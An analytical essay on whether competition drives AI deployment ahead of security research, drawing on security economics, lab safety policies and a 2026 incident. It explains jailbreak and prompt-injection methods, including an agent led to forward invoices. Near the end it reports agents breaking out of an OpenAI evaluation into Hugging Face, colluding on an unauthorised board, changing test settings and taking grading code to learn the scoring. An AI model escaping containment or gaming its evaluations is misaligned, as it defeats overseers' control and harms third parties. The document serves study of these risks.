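# Whether commercial pressure to deploy AI is outpacing security research, and whether that research is pointed in the right direction

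## What do the two claims say, and what counts as AI security?

AI security is the work of protecting artificial intelligence systems, and whatever connects to them, from people or programs that try to make them fail, leak information or do harm. It began as a specialty within machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from example data instead of following rules written by a person. Companies and public bodies have since built AI into software development, customer service and infrastructure, and two complaints have followed. The pace claim is that companies put AI into use faster than anyone learns to secure it. The direction claim is that researchers are working on the wrong problems.

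People often make the two claims together, but neither implies the other. Research on the right problems could still fall behind if companies deployed AI very fast, and slow deployment could limit the damage from research on the wrong ones. But if researchers are working on the wrong problems, more time and money for the same work will not close the gap between security research and deployment.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) state the pace claim in *AI Security Priorities*. As of early 2026, they write, AI was entering critical economic, governmental and national security functions faster than the institutions responsible for securing it were adapting. Several of them work for companies that sell AI security services, a conflict of interest they disclose, so their statement is more useful as a formulation of the claim than as proof of it. The claim compares two speeds, so rapid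 adoption alone does not establish it, and neither does the discovery of flaws, since all software has flaws.

A stronger form of the claim is that commercial pressure causes the gap, with companies releasing early because a rival will if they wait. This needs separate support, since a gap could also open because the problem is hard. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of formal security proof that exists for some cryptography. Developers mostly adopt protections because they appear to work. Even a company in no hurry therefore could not buy a language model with proven security.

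The direction claim has three versions. The first is that companies and funders put too much into capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, or do it better or more cheaply, and too little into security. The second is that security researchers publish too many demonstrations that an attack is possible and too little threat analysis, which studies who attacks, with what access, by what means, how often and at what cost. This second complaint is several years old. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argued that algorithmic defences had not much improved the security of working systems, because real deployments often violate the assumptions behind them. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues reported a related mismatch in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), after surveying practitioners. The third version, which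 *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) defends by counting papers, is that researchers produce too many attacks and too few defences.

A reform that satisfied some of these critics could fail to satisfy others. For example, if many researchers switched from studying attacks to building defences, they might produce excellent defences against attacks that nobody carries out.

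### Security and safety

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI, including harm from accidents and from systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. It overlaps with AI security, and writers distinguish the two in different ways. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish them by intent. They use safety for unintended harm and security for deliberate attacks on a system's confidentiality (its secrets stay secret), integrity (it does what it should) and availability (it works when people need it).

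Their example is a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. She adds a checksum, a short number computed from the text, so that Bob can recompute it and notice if noise has changed anything. The checksum doesn't help against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and can compute a new checksum for the altered text. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Noise and Eve may do the same damage to the message, but they require different tools. Similarly, a self-driving car can be safe in ordinary traffic but still open to remote hacking, and a medical system can keep intruders out but still give biased results.

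AI security and AI safety overlap in practice. A hijacked car that crashes, for example, is a failure of both. A rogue AI agent is even harder to classify. Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety, whereas Gekker and colleagues count the containment of potentially malicious agents as security. They also include guarding a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft, judging whether models make cyberattacks easier, and using AI to defend ordinary computers. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), from a company that sells security products, notes that researchers, policymakers and practitioners still define both terms inconsistently. It then offers its own definitions, which add accountability to security and place fairness and ethics under safety. The number of "AI security" papers, jobs or grants can therefore change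 a good deal depending on which definition is used.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, wants and can change. A spam filter that learns from email is a good example, partly because it is one of the oldest targets in the field.

One way attackers differ is in how much they know about the system. A spammer might know the filter's training data and exactly how it scores each word, which researchers call a white-box setting. More plausibly, the spammer can only send test messages to a personal account and see which ones arrive, which is a black-box setting. Many real cases fall between the two.

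An attacker's ability to alter a system's inputs or training data is a separate matter. Every spammer controls the wording of their own emails. If the filter keeps learning from new mail, the spammer can also influence some of its training data, though perhaps only a tiny share.

Attacks also differ in their goal. Getting one fraudulent message into an inbox violates the email filter's integrity. Making the filter so unreliable that people switch it off destroys its availability, and finding out whose mail it was trained on breaches confidentiality.

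Researchers have studied several of these combinations. In 2004, two teams showed that small changes to a message could get it past the simple classifiers then in use. In 2008, another team attacked the training stage by writing "spam" filled with long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on it began to reject legitimate mail too. That team assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the filter and its data. Vassilev and colleagues defend such generous assumptions as a way to test a system against the worst case. This is reasonable as long as nobody mistakes the worst case for the usual one, and much of the dispute over the direction of research is about whether people make that mistake.

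### The main attacks

Poisoning corrupts what a model learns, usually by inserting or altering training data. For models that learn from the web, an attacker might buy an expired domain that a published dataset still links to and replace the pages there.

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model, often through poisoning. The model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph, and then gives the answer the attacker picked.

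Evasion happens after training. The attacker gives the model an adversarial example, which is an input altered to make the model produce an error. In one experiment, researchers put black and white stickers on a road sign, and a vision system failed to recognise the sign.

In model stealing, also called model extraction, the attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a working copy without the owner's consent. Membership inference uses a model's outputs to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, confirming that someone's record was included is by itself a breach of that person's privacy.

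A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer has trained it to refuse. Some attackers ask the model to play a character without scruples. Others disguise the request, for instance by writing it in Base64, a standard text encoding. The disguise can work because the model learned to read Base64 in its general training, while its refusal training covered mostly plain language.

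Prompt injection places instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. The user is often the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues call this hidden kind "indirect" and also recognise a "direct" kind, which the user types. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines prompt injection to include both kinds in its account of the 2026 risk list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks. A statistic about "prompt injection" may therefore include many jailbreaks.

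### From classifiers to agents

The early targets were narrow classifiers that sorted mail, recognised images or flagged fraud inside a larger system. Attackers tried to make them give the wrong label. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to do this to neural networks, the layered models behind modern AI. They used the model's own mathematics to calculate which small change to an input would flip the answer. A decade of research on attacks and defences followed, and for much of that time "AI security" roughly meant this research.

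Large language models, which generate text by predicting it piece by piece, pose different security problems from earlier AI systems. *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* (Debar, Laskov and colleagues, 2024) lists several differences. Much of the training data is public, so attackers can read it and add to it. Training is so expensive that most organisations build on someone else's model, often after several rounds of adjustment by parties they know little about. And because one model serves schools, hospitals and programmers, nobody can list in advance everything that would count as a failure.

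Another flaw is that applications give a language model its instructions and the material it is to work on as a single stretch of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a form field meant for a name or address and the database runs them. Developers can mark off untrusted text or train models to give it less authority, but as of March 2025 no measure gave full protection.

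The damage a chatbot can do is usually limited to a bad answer. An agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools, can do more. Software around the model gives it a task, reads its reply, carries out any action the reply calls for and adds the result to the model's next input. Suppose a user asks an email agent to summarise the day's messages, and one of them contains a line telling the assistant to forward recent invoices to an outside address. That line enters the model's input alongside the user's request. If the model treats it as an instruction, the software sends the invoices using permissions the user legitimately granted, and the attacker doesn't have to steal a password or tamper with the model. Researchers have also described a message that tells the agent to send copies of the message to every contact, which would make it a worm.

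So the harm from a fooled agent depends on both how easily it is fooled and what it can reach. OWASP (2026) presents the same shift as the next stage for practitioners, who should enforce limits on what AI can access and do, assuming that it will sometimes fail. In its 2026 list, "excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or freedom than its job needs, rose from sixth place to third.

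### Three problems that share a headline

News about "AI and hacking" tends to mix three things. The first is an attack on an AI system, such as prompt injection or the theft of a model. The second is an attack carried out with AI, where a criminal uses a model to find software flaws or write convincing fraudulent messages, and the victim may own no AI. The third is a flaw in AI-written code, which usually arises without an attacker when a model produces an insecure pattern and nobody catches it before release.

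NIST divides the subject slightly differently. Its draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 covers securing AI systems, defending with AI and thwarting AI-enabled attacks, with no separate heading for AI-written code. Some cases belong in more than one category. For example, Debar and colleagues describe a poisoned coding model that would systematically write vulnerable programs. The poisoning is an attack on an AI system, but its effects would appear as flaws in the code the model writes.

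The separation matters for the pace claim because only attacks on AI systems bear directly on whether the AI products companies have deployed are secure. A wave of AI-assisted break-ins shows only that attackers have better tools. Bad AI-written code is evidence of hasty adoption if the people who shipped it skipped checks they would have made on a colleague's work.

### What would count as evidence

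The pace claim would gain support if frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, went ahead with releases despite unfinished security tests or known serious flaws. Releases that a lab delayed or cancelled on security grounds would be evidence against it. For adopters, the organisations that use AI built wholly or partly by others, the relevant comparison is between how fast use and security checks spread. Blaming commercial pressure requires further evidence, such as a record of a company cutting its tests short because a competitor was about to launch.

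Incident counts are hard to interpret. OWASP's practitioners ranked prompt injection first in 2026, yet Infosecurity Magazine reports that raw incident numbers would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had easier methods or if victims never noticed the attacks. An argument that treats few incidents as a sign of great danger therefore needs an independent check. A rising count is also ambiguous without data on how many systems were exposed.

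For the direction claim, shares of papers, money and staff can show that capability research is much larger than security research, but showing that the split is wrong requires a standard for the right one, such as the priorities of people who defend systems for a living. Testing the charge of too little threat analysis requires comparing the access that researchers assume attackers have with the access attackers actually have. The charge would be weaker if attacks first described in papers were later used in practice, which may have happened at least once. Around 2016, some eight years after the study of poisoned spam filters, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's filter. Nothing suggests that they had read the study, but it had described a real threat.

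Comparing the number of attack papers with the number of defence papers can mislead, because some attack papers provide tests that defences need. The field has a history of defences that looked strong against weak attacks and then failed against better ones, so Vassilev and colleagues want every new defence tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence. Better evidence that defence research is neglected would be a shortage of defences that survive such testing and that organisations can afford to run.

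## Why might competition lead companies to release insecure AI?

Most of the argument is older than modern AI. Its classic statement is *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), in which the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad engineering. He was writing about operating systems, cash machines and smartcards, but three of his points also apply to AI: early entrants gain a lasting advantage, much of the harm from a breach falls on people other than the seller, and buyers can't tell a secure product from an insecure one.

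### The advantage of being early

Anderson gave three reasons why information technology markets reward speed. First, a product is worth more to each user when more people use it. Second, the first copy costs a lot to make but later copies cost almost nothing, so price competition pushes prices towards zero and sellers need another way to keep customers. Third, switching is expensive for customers who have built their work around one product. One or two firms tend to dominate such markets, and a company that arrives late with a better product may find few customers left to win. Anderson described the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", which he considered perfectly rational.

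Winning a market also depends on outside developers. An operating system needs people to write programs for it, and strict access controls make their work harder. Windows 95 and 98 shipped with little security, and programmers could easily bypass the controls in Windows NT. In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) attributes this to Microsoft's competition with the Mac and OS/2, a rival operating system, rather than to careless engineers. A company that sells AI agents faces a similar choice, because each permission request or blocked tool makes an agent safer but less convenient to build on.

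It is less clear how well Anderson's three conditions hold for AI. Training a large model is a huge fixed cost, as the first condition requires, but each answer also uses computing time, whereas an extra copy of Windows cost next to nothing. One person's chatbot doesn't become much more useful because strangers use it too, and a business that only exchanges text with a model can often switch to a rival's. Lock-in is more likely where a company has connected an agent to its email, files and internal software. The reward for being early is therefore probably larger for agents than for chatbots, and a security failure in an agent can also do more damage.

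### Costs that fall on other people

Anderson opened with the example of fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer, who found it almost impossible to meet. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security yet had much less fraud. Liability seems to have led them to spend more effectively, so a small security budget is not by itself a sign of neglect.

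In other cases the victim has no dealings with the person who could have prevented the harm. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist Hal Varian, in which someone might pay $100 for software to protect their own computer, but not $1 to stop criminals using that computer to attack Amazon. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) concluded that such costs may lead to "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity by private companies.

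If an email agent forwards invoices to a stranger, the leak harms the user and also the clients and suppliers named in the invoices, who never chose the agent. The company that built the model may lose nothing unless the user finds out, blames the model and stops using it.

### Buyers who cannot judge security

Anderson took his third point from the economist George Akerlof's work on used cars. Suppose a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons remain on the market. Buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000.

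Software security has the same problem. A company that spends six more months securing an AI product raises its costs, but the product looks no different in a sales demonstration. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes a later statement by Anderson and a colleague that most users cannot tell good security from bad, and that developers therefore get no reward for strengthening their code.

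Independent certification, the obvious remedy, has incentive problems of its own. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, the vendor pays the evaluator and can shop around for the one likely to ask the fewest questions. Under the older American scheme, known as the Orange Book, the government both evaluated products and relied on the results. Anderson and his colleague reported that some schemes were so badly managed that approved products were less secure than randomly chosen ones. The same temptation to pick a lenient evaluator exists when AI companies choose and pay their own outside testers.

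Sellers in Akerlof's used-car market know the quality of their cars, but an AI developer may not know how secure its own model is, because nobody can yet prove a language model secure. Honest disclosure would then help AI buyers less than car buyers, and better ways to measure security would have to come first.

### A worked example

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, offered a way to put numbers on a company's choice. Their model starts with a system's vulnerability, v, which is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra on security. Spending an amount z lowers that probability, but each additional unit helps less than the one before. One of the simplest formulas that fits their assumptions is:

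breach probability = v / (z + 1)

Let L be the loss that the company itself would suffer from a breach, and suppose for simplicity that an attack is certain to come. The company wants to minimise its expected loss plus its spending:

total cost = vL / (z + 1) + z

One more unit of security costs 1 and cuts the expected loss by about vL / (z + 1)². The company should keep spending until the saving has fallen to 1. At that point (z + 1)² = vL, which gives:

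z = √(vL) − 1

As an illustration, take v = 0.64 and a total loss of 100. If the company bears the whole loss, vL is 64 and its square root is 8, so the company spends 8 − 1 = 7. The breach probability falls from 0.64 to 0.64 / 8 = 0.08.

Suppose instead that three quarters of the loss falls on other people and the company bears 25. Then vL is 16, the company spends 3, and the breach probability is 0.16. The company has calculated correctly, but it leaves out the loss it doesn't have to pay.

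Competition makes delay costly. Gordon and Loeb left first-mover advantages out of their model, so this step extends it. If each unit of security work also delays the release enough to lose 3 in sales, a unit costs 4 in all. The company now stops adding security work when vL / (z + 1)² = 4. With vL still at 16, z + 1 is 2, so the company spends 1 on security and the breach probability is 0.32.

| Situation | Loss the company bears | Full cost of a unit of security | Spending on security | Breach probability | Expected loss to others |
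|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company bears the whole loss | 100 | 1 | 7 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Company bears a quarter of it | 25 | 1 | 3 | 0.16 | 12 |
| Company bears a quarter, and delay costs sales | 25 | 4 | 1 | 0.32 | 24 |

Delay would lead even a company that bore the whole loss to spend 3 instead of 7. But the lost sales are mostly not a loss to society, because the customers buy from a rival.

The model also shows why an insecure product is weak evidence of commercial pressure, since even the company that pays for everything accepts an 8% chance of a breach. Gordon and Loeb found that, for the two families of formulas they studied, a company should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would expect without extra security. In one of these families, highly exposed systems are so expensive to protect that the best amount to spend can be zero. If language models are similarly expensive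 to secure against prompt injection, even a company with no rivals might spend little on it. However, the model doesn't include the options of holding the product back or limiting what it can reach, and Gordon and Loeb did not intend it for catastrophic losses.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme contest, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

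A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But the team also makes a disaster more likely in the cases it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), or s = 1 (full safety) if µ/(en) is greater than 1.

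Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them and when the enmity between them is greater. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions, but five teams take so few that the risk of disaster is 60%.

The risk is usually higher when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. If each team in this example knows only its own capability, the formulas give a risk of 33% with two teams and 67% with five, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble on fewer precautions. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the risk is 42% with two teams and again 67% with five, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

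These results have exceptions. When skill and enmity both matter little, it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own, though knowing no team's capability is never more dangerous than either. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams but 4.0% with five.

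The model fits repeated product releases imperfectly. A company that falls behind can regain the lead months later, so it has less reason to gamble on any one launch. Companies can also repair products after release, and customers can punish those that don't, whereas teams in the model choose their precautions only once and have no customers.

Other differences make the real situation worse. In the model, a disaster leaves the winning team with nothing, whereas a company usually survives a security breach, so it has less to fear from cutting corners. Companies also compete repeatedly, which gives them many chances to respond to a rival's shortcuts with their own. Armstrong and colleagues described teams lowering their precautions little by little in this way, though their equations calculate only the end point. But repeated competition also lets companies agree on common standards and notice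 when someone breaks them. The model explains how teams that all want to avoid a disaster could still run a high risk of one, but its percentages are not estimates for real companies.

### What pushes the other way

Reputation gives companies a reason to invest in security even when the law doesn't make them pay for a breach. This incentive works only if customers hear about the breach and know whose product failed. Business customers can do more than consumers, since many employ security staff who can demand tests or put requirements into contracts. But Anderson was sceptical of corporate buyers too. In his experience, managers often knowingly bought poor products from big-name suppliers because this made them less likely to be fired when something went wrong.

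A company can also try to show that it takes security seriously. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a paper on the Bank of Canada's website, models a market in which clients cannot see how much companies spend on security. Companies may signal their spending to attract clients, but they still spend too little. In the model, regulators can correct this by setting a minimum level of security spending, or through consumer protection that moves the cost of attacks from clients to companies. In the worked example, consumer protection would raise the loss the company bears from 25 towards 100.

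Insurers could have a similar effect by charging careless companies more. Anderson recalled that researchers were asking in 2005 why the market for insurance against cyberattacks had stayed so small. One possible reason was that a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, could spread quickly and hit many policyholders at once. Another was that it was difficult to assign liability or establish a claim. The market was later helped by laws that made companies notify people whose data they had lost, because the cost of writing to five million customers is easy for an insurer to understand. Insurers of AI products would again face the risk of many claims at once, since many businesses build on the same few models and a single flaw could produce claims from all of them.

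Security may also help a product sell. In a consensus statement on research priorities drawn up in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote that uncertainty about safety is holding back adoption. If so, delay costs a company less than it appears to. In the worked example, if each unit of security attracted enough cautious customers to make up the 3 in lost sales, the company would go back to spending 3 instead of 1.

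Customer demand may still not be enough to make companies secure their AI. Bengio and colleagues noted that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they called for stronger incentives and accountability. Gekker and colleagues want public money for protections that individual companies "cannot justify commercially". Gekker and colleagues have commercial interests, but their reasoning follows directly from the externality problem.

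### Microsoft's late correction

Microsoft's change of course in 2002 is a useful historical test of whether markets correct insecurity. In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through the company's web server software, IIS. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, urged businesses hit by both to look for alternatives. Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner: Consider Dumping IIS* (2001) reported that he admitted rival products had flaws too, but said IIS was more expensive to own because it needed patches "almost weekly". In eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS* he compared it to a Fiat, which he said people should buy only if they are prepared for a lot of repairs.

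Pescatore's advice eased the lemons problem because any buyer could count the hours their staff spent patching a web server, even though few could inspect its code.

Less than four months later, on 15 January 2002, Bill Gates told all Microsoft employees to put security ahead of new features when the two conflicted. His memo, which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed in full, gave commercial reasons. Microsoft's reputation had become more vulnerable, and some corporations were slow to move their business online because existing platforms weren't good enough. Microsoft was promoting .NET, a new platform for online services, and needed customers to trust it. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) named Code Red, Nimda and the earlier "I Love You" attack as the events that led to the memo.

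The change was expensive. Microsoft says it ordered more than 11,000 Windows engineers to stop all development work in early 2002 for a ten-week security effort. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the process that grew out of this and similar efforts. Engineers wrote threat models while designing a product, ran tools that scan code for errors, and submitted the finished software to a security team outside their own group. Lipner and Howard, who worked on security at Microsoft, wrote that the early efforts significantly affected product schedules and would have been much harder without support from top management.

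The results were encouraging. Microsoft issued 40 security bulletins rated critical or important in the first 320 days after releasing Windows 2000, but 9 in the same period after Windows Server 2003. A later count that Lipner gave to eWeek showed a smaller proportional fall, from 62 to 24. Both counts are Microsoft's own, and the number of bulletins depends partly on how hard outsiders look for flaws. Lipner and Howard thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions.

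So customers did help force a correction, but only more than six years after the launch of Windows 95. By then Windows had beaten the Mac and OS/2, and Microsoft could slow down without losing its lead. This is roughly what one would expect from "get it right by version 3".

Microsoft's 2002 commitment to put security ahead of new features did not last. In 2023 hackers working for the Chinese government broke into the company's Exchange email service and read senior American officials' messages. Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024) quotes the board's finding that the intrusion was preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The board also concluded that the company had "drifted away from this ethos", as GeekWire reported, and suggested that its leaders consider prioritizing security over new features again.

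One company's history cannot establish how markets usually behave, and Gates's memo also cited the terrorist attacks of September 2001. But the case suggests three conditions for a correction: Microsoft's customers could see the damage, they had other web servers to choose from, and the company's engineers knew how to remove many of the flaws. Customers of AI companies often have alternatives too. However, the damage can be harder to see than a worm knocking out web servers, because a business may never learn that a hidden instruction made its agent leak a file. AI companies also could not remove prompt injection from their models even if they stopped all other work for ten weeks.

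## Do the leading AI companies release models before their security is ready?

During 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic held back new models because they judged their safeguards inadequate, so competition does not always stop labs from waiting. Other evidence is less reassuring, because both companies' safety rules take rivals' behaviour into account and OpenAI lost control of its own agents during a test in July.

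### What the companies' own rules allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to hold back models that reach either of two thresholds of ability. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing kind of severe harm significantly easier, for example by automating cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company then needs safeguards during development too, and it promises to halt further development until it has specified them.

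The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another company releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

OpenAI reasons that a safeguard prevents less harm once criminals can get the same help elsewhere. This makes some sense for misuse but none for flaws that hurt a company's own customers, because an agent that leaks files is no safer for its users when a competitor's agent leaks them too. The conditions prevent OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards secretly, but they also tie its minimum to the least careful rival, which is close to the gradual lowering of precautions that Armstrong and colleagues described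 in their race model. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, and *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked it to growing pressure on developers to deploy quickly.

Anthropic went further and, in February 2026, dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put required protections in place in time. The commitment came from the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of capability with required protections, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also told Business Insider, according to Firstpost, that the decision reflected "heightened competition"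 and a lack of effective regulation.

This is direct evidence that competition weakened a lab's rules, because the company itself gave that reason. But it concerns a promise, and is only weak evidence of how any particular model was tested. Nine months later Anthropic did pause some releases, although it had withdrawn its promise to do so. The version of the policy in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still addresses rivals in an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

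Both sets of rules concern catastrophes rather than everyday AI security. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, has a lower threshold that includes single incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but the company decides for itself what is acceptable. An email agent that leaks a customer's invoices would fall far below both thresholds. A lab could therefore keep every promise in these documents and still sell agents with serious security flaws.

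### Faster releases and faster tests

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. That pace leaves little time to test each model from scratch, but the dates alone do not show that Google skipped any testing, because closely related models can share much of it and a company can begin long before launch.

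When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that it could now improve models more often, with less training than before, and needed evaluations suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment". Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. Slower investigations, in which human experts attack the model or outside laboratories examine it, take place when OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group requests them. The company offers independent evaluation for models that need deeper testing, but only "when available and feasible".

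Automating tests doesn't necessarily lower standards, because a company can repeat an automated test on every version of a model, which it could never do with a panel of specialists. But an automated test finds only what its designers thought to look for. OpenAI acknowledges a related problem and treats any one-off test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people might later get the model to do.

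The report on OpenAI's "adjusted" safeguards noted that by April 2025 the company also faced accusations of lowering its safety standards. The accusation fits OpenAI's incentives, but a record of how long testers had with each model would be much better evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even if the newspaper was right, moving specialists into other teams could either weaken their influence or bring them closer to the engineers whose work they assess.

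### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of an OpenAI test of their hacking ability and into Hugging Face, a platform that developers use to share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers.

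OpenAI's own systems were also affected. According to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, quoted in *AI #195* (2026), on 19 July five agents, building on the work of others, ran commands on the company's research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

Hugging Face suffered an intrusion, and the remedies were ordinary security measures, though some writers would class the incident as a failure of safety rather than security because no outside attacker was involved.

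OpenAI described the gaps a month later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, such as its internal coding agents and largest training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. After the break-in, it paused frontier-model research jobs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and checked each kind of job before letting it resume. It also required stronger sandboxes (sealed environments for running untrusted programs), separated risky jobs from the internet so that one compromised program could not open a way out by itself, and reduced programs' permanent permissions.

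In the new monitoring, simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated systems, which review the model's tool use and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

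OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches, which gives some idea of what a lab saves by monitoring less. The company also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions, for two weeks on models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources to safety.

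The incident supports the claim that security lagged behind capability. A study of release dates would miss this evidence because the model that escaped, according to Heath, was unreleased. Delaying a release does not protect outsiders from a model that is already working inside the lab with access to tools. Unlike a cure for prompt injection, the fixes were already available, since engineers have known for decades how to isolate networks and limit permissions. OpenAI could have done more of this before July, though it would have involved tradeoffs.

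OpenAI may have held back to save time or money, or it may have misjudged which jobs were dangerous. Other labs made similar mistakes. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed tests in which their models gained access to real organisations. We would expect several competitors to fail in the same way if they were all rushing, but also if they all underestimated a new kind of risk.

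OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". On 16 November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Foreseeability is the right issue to argue about because it separates an honest mistake from a known risk that the company chose to take. The lawsuit may also force OpenAI to hand over internal documents, which could eventually be better evidence of its reasons than any public statement.

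### The first Critical model

Soon after the break-in, OpenAI had to apply the strictest part of its framework for the first time. On 7 August it determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability. On 1 September it confirmed this in *Path to Astra* (2026) and said the model needed stronger safeguards. By 11 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand was so heavy that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save computing capacity.

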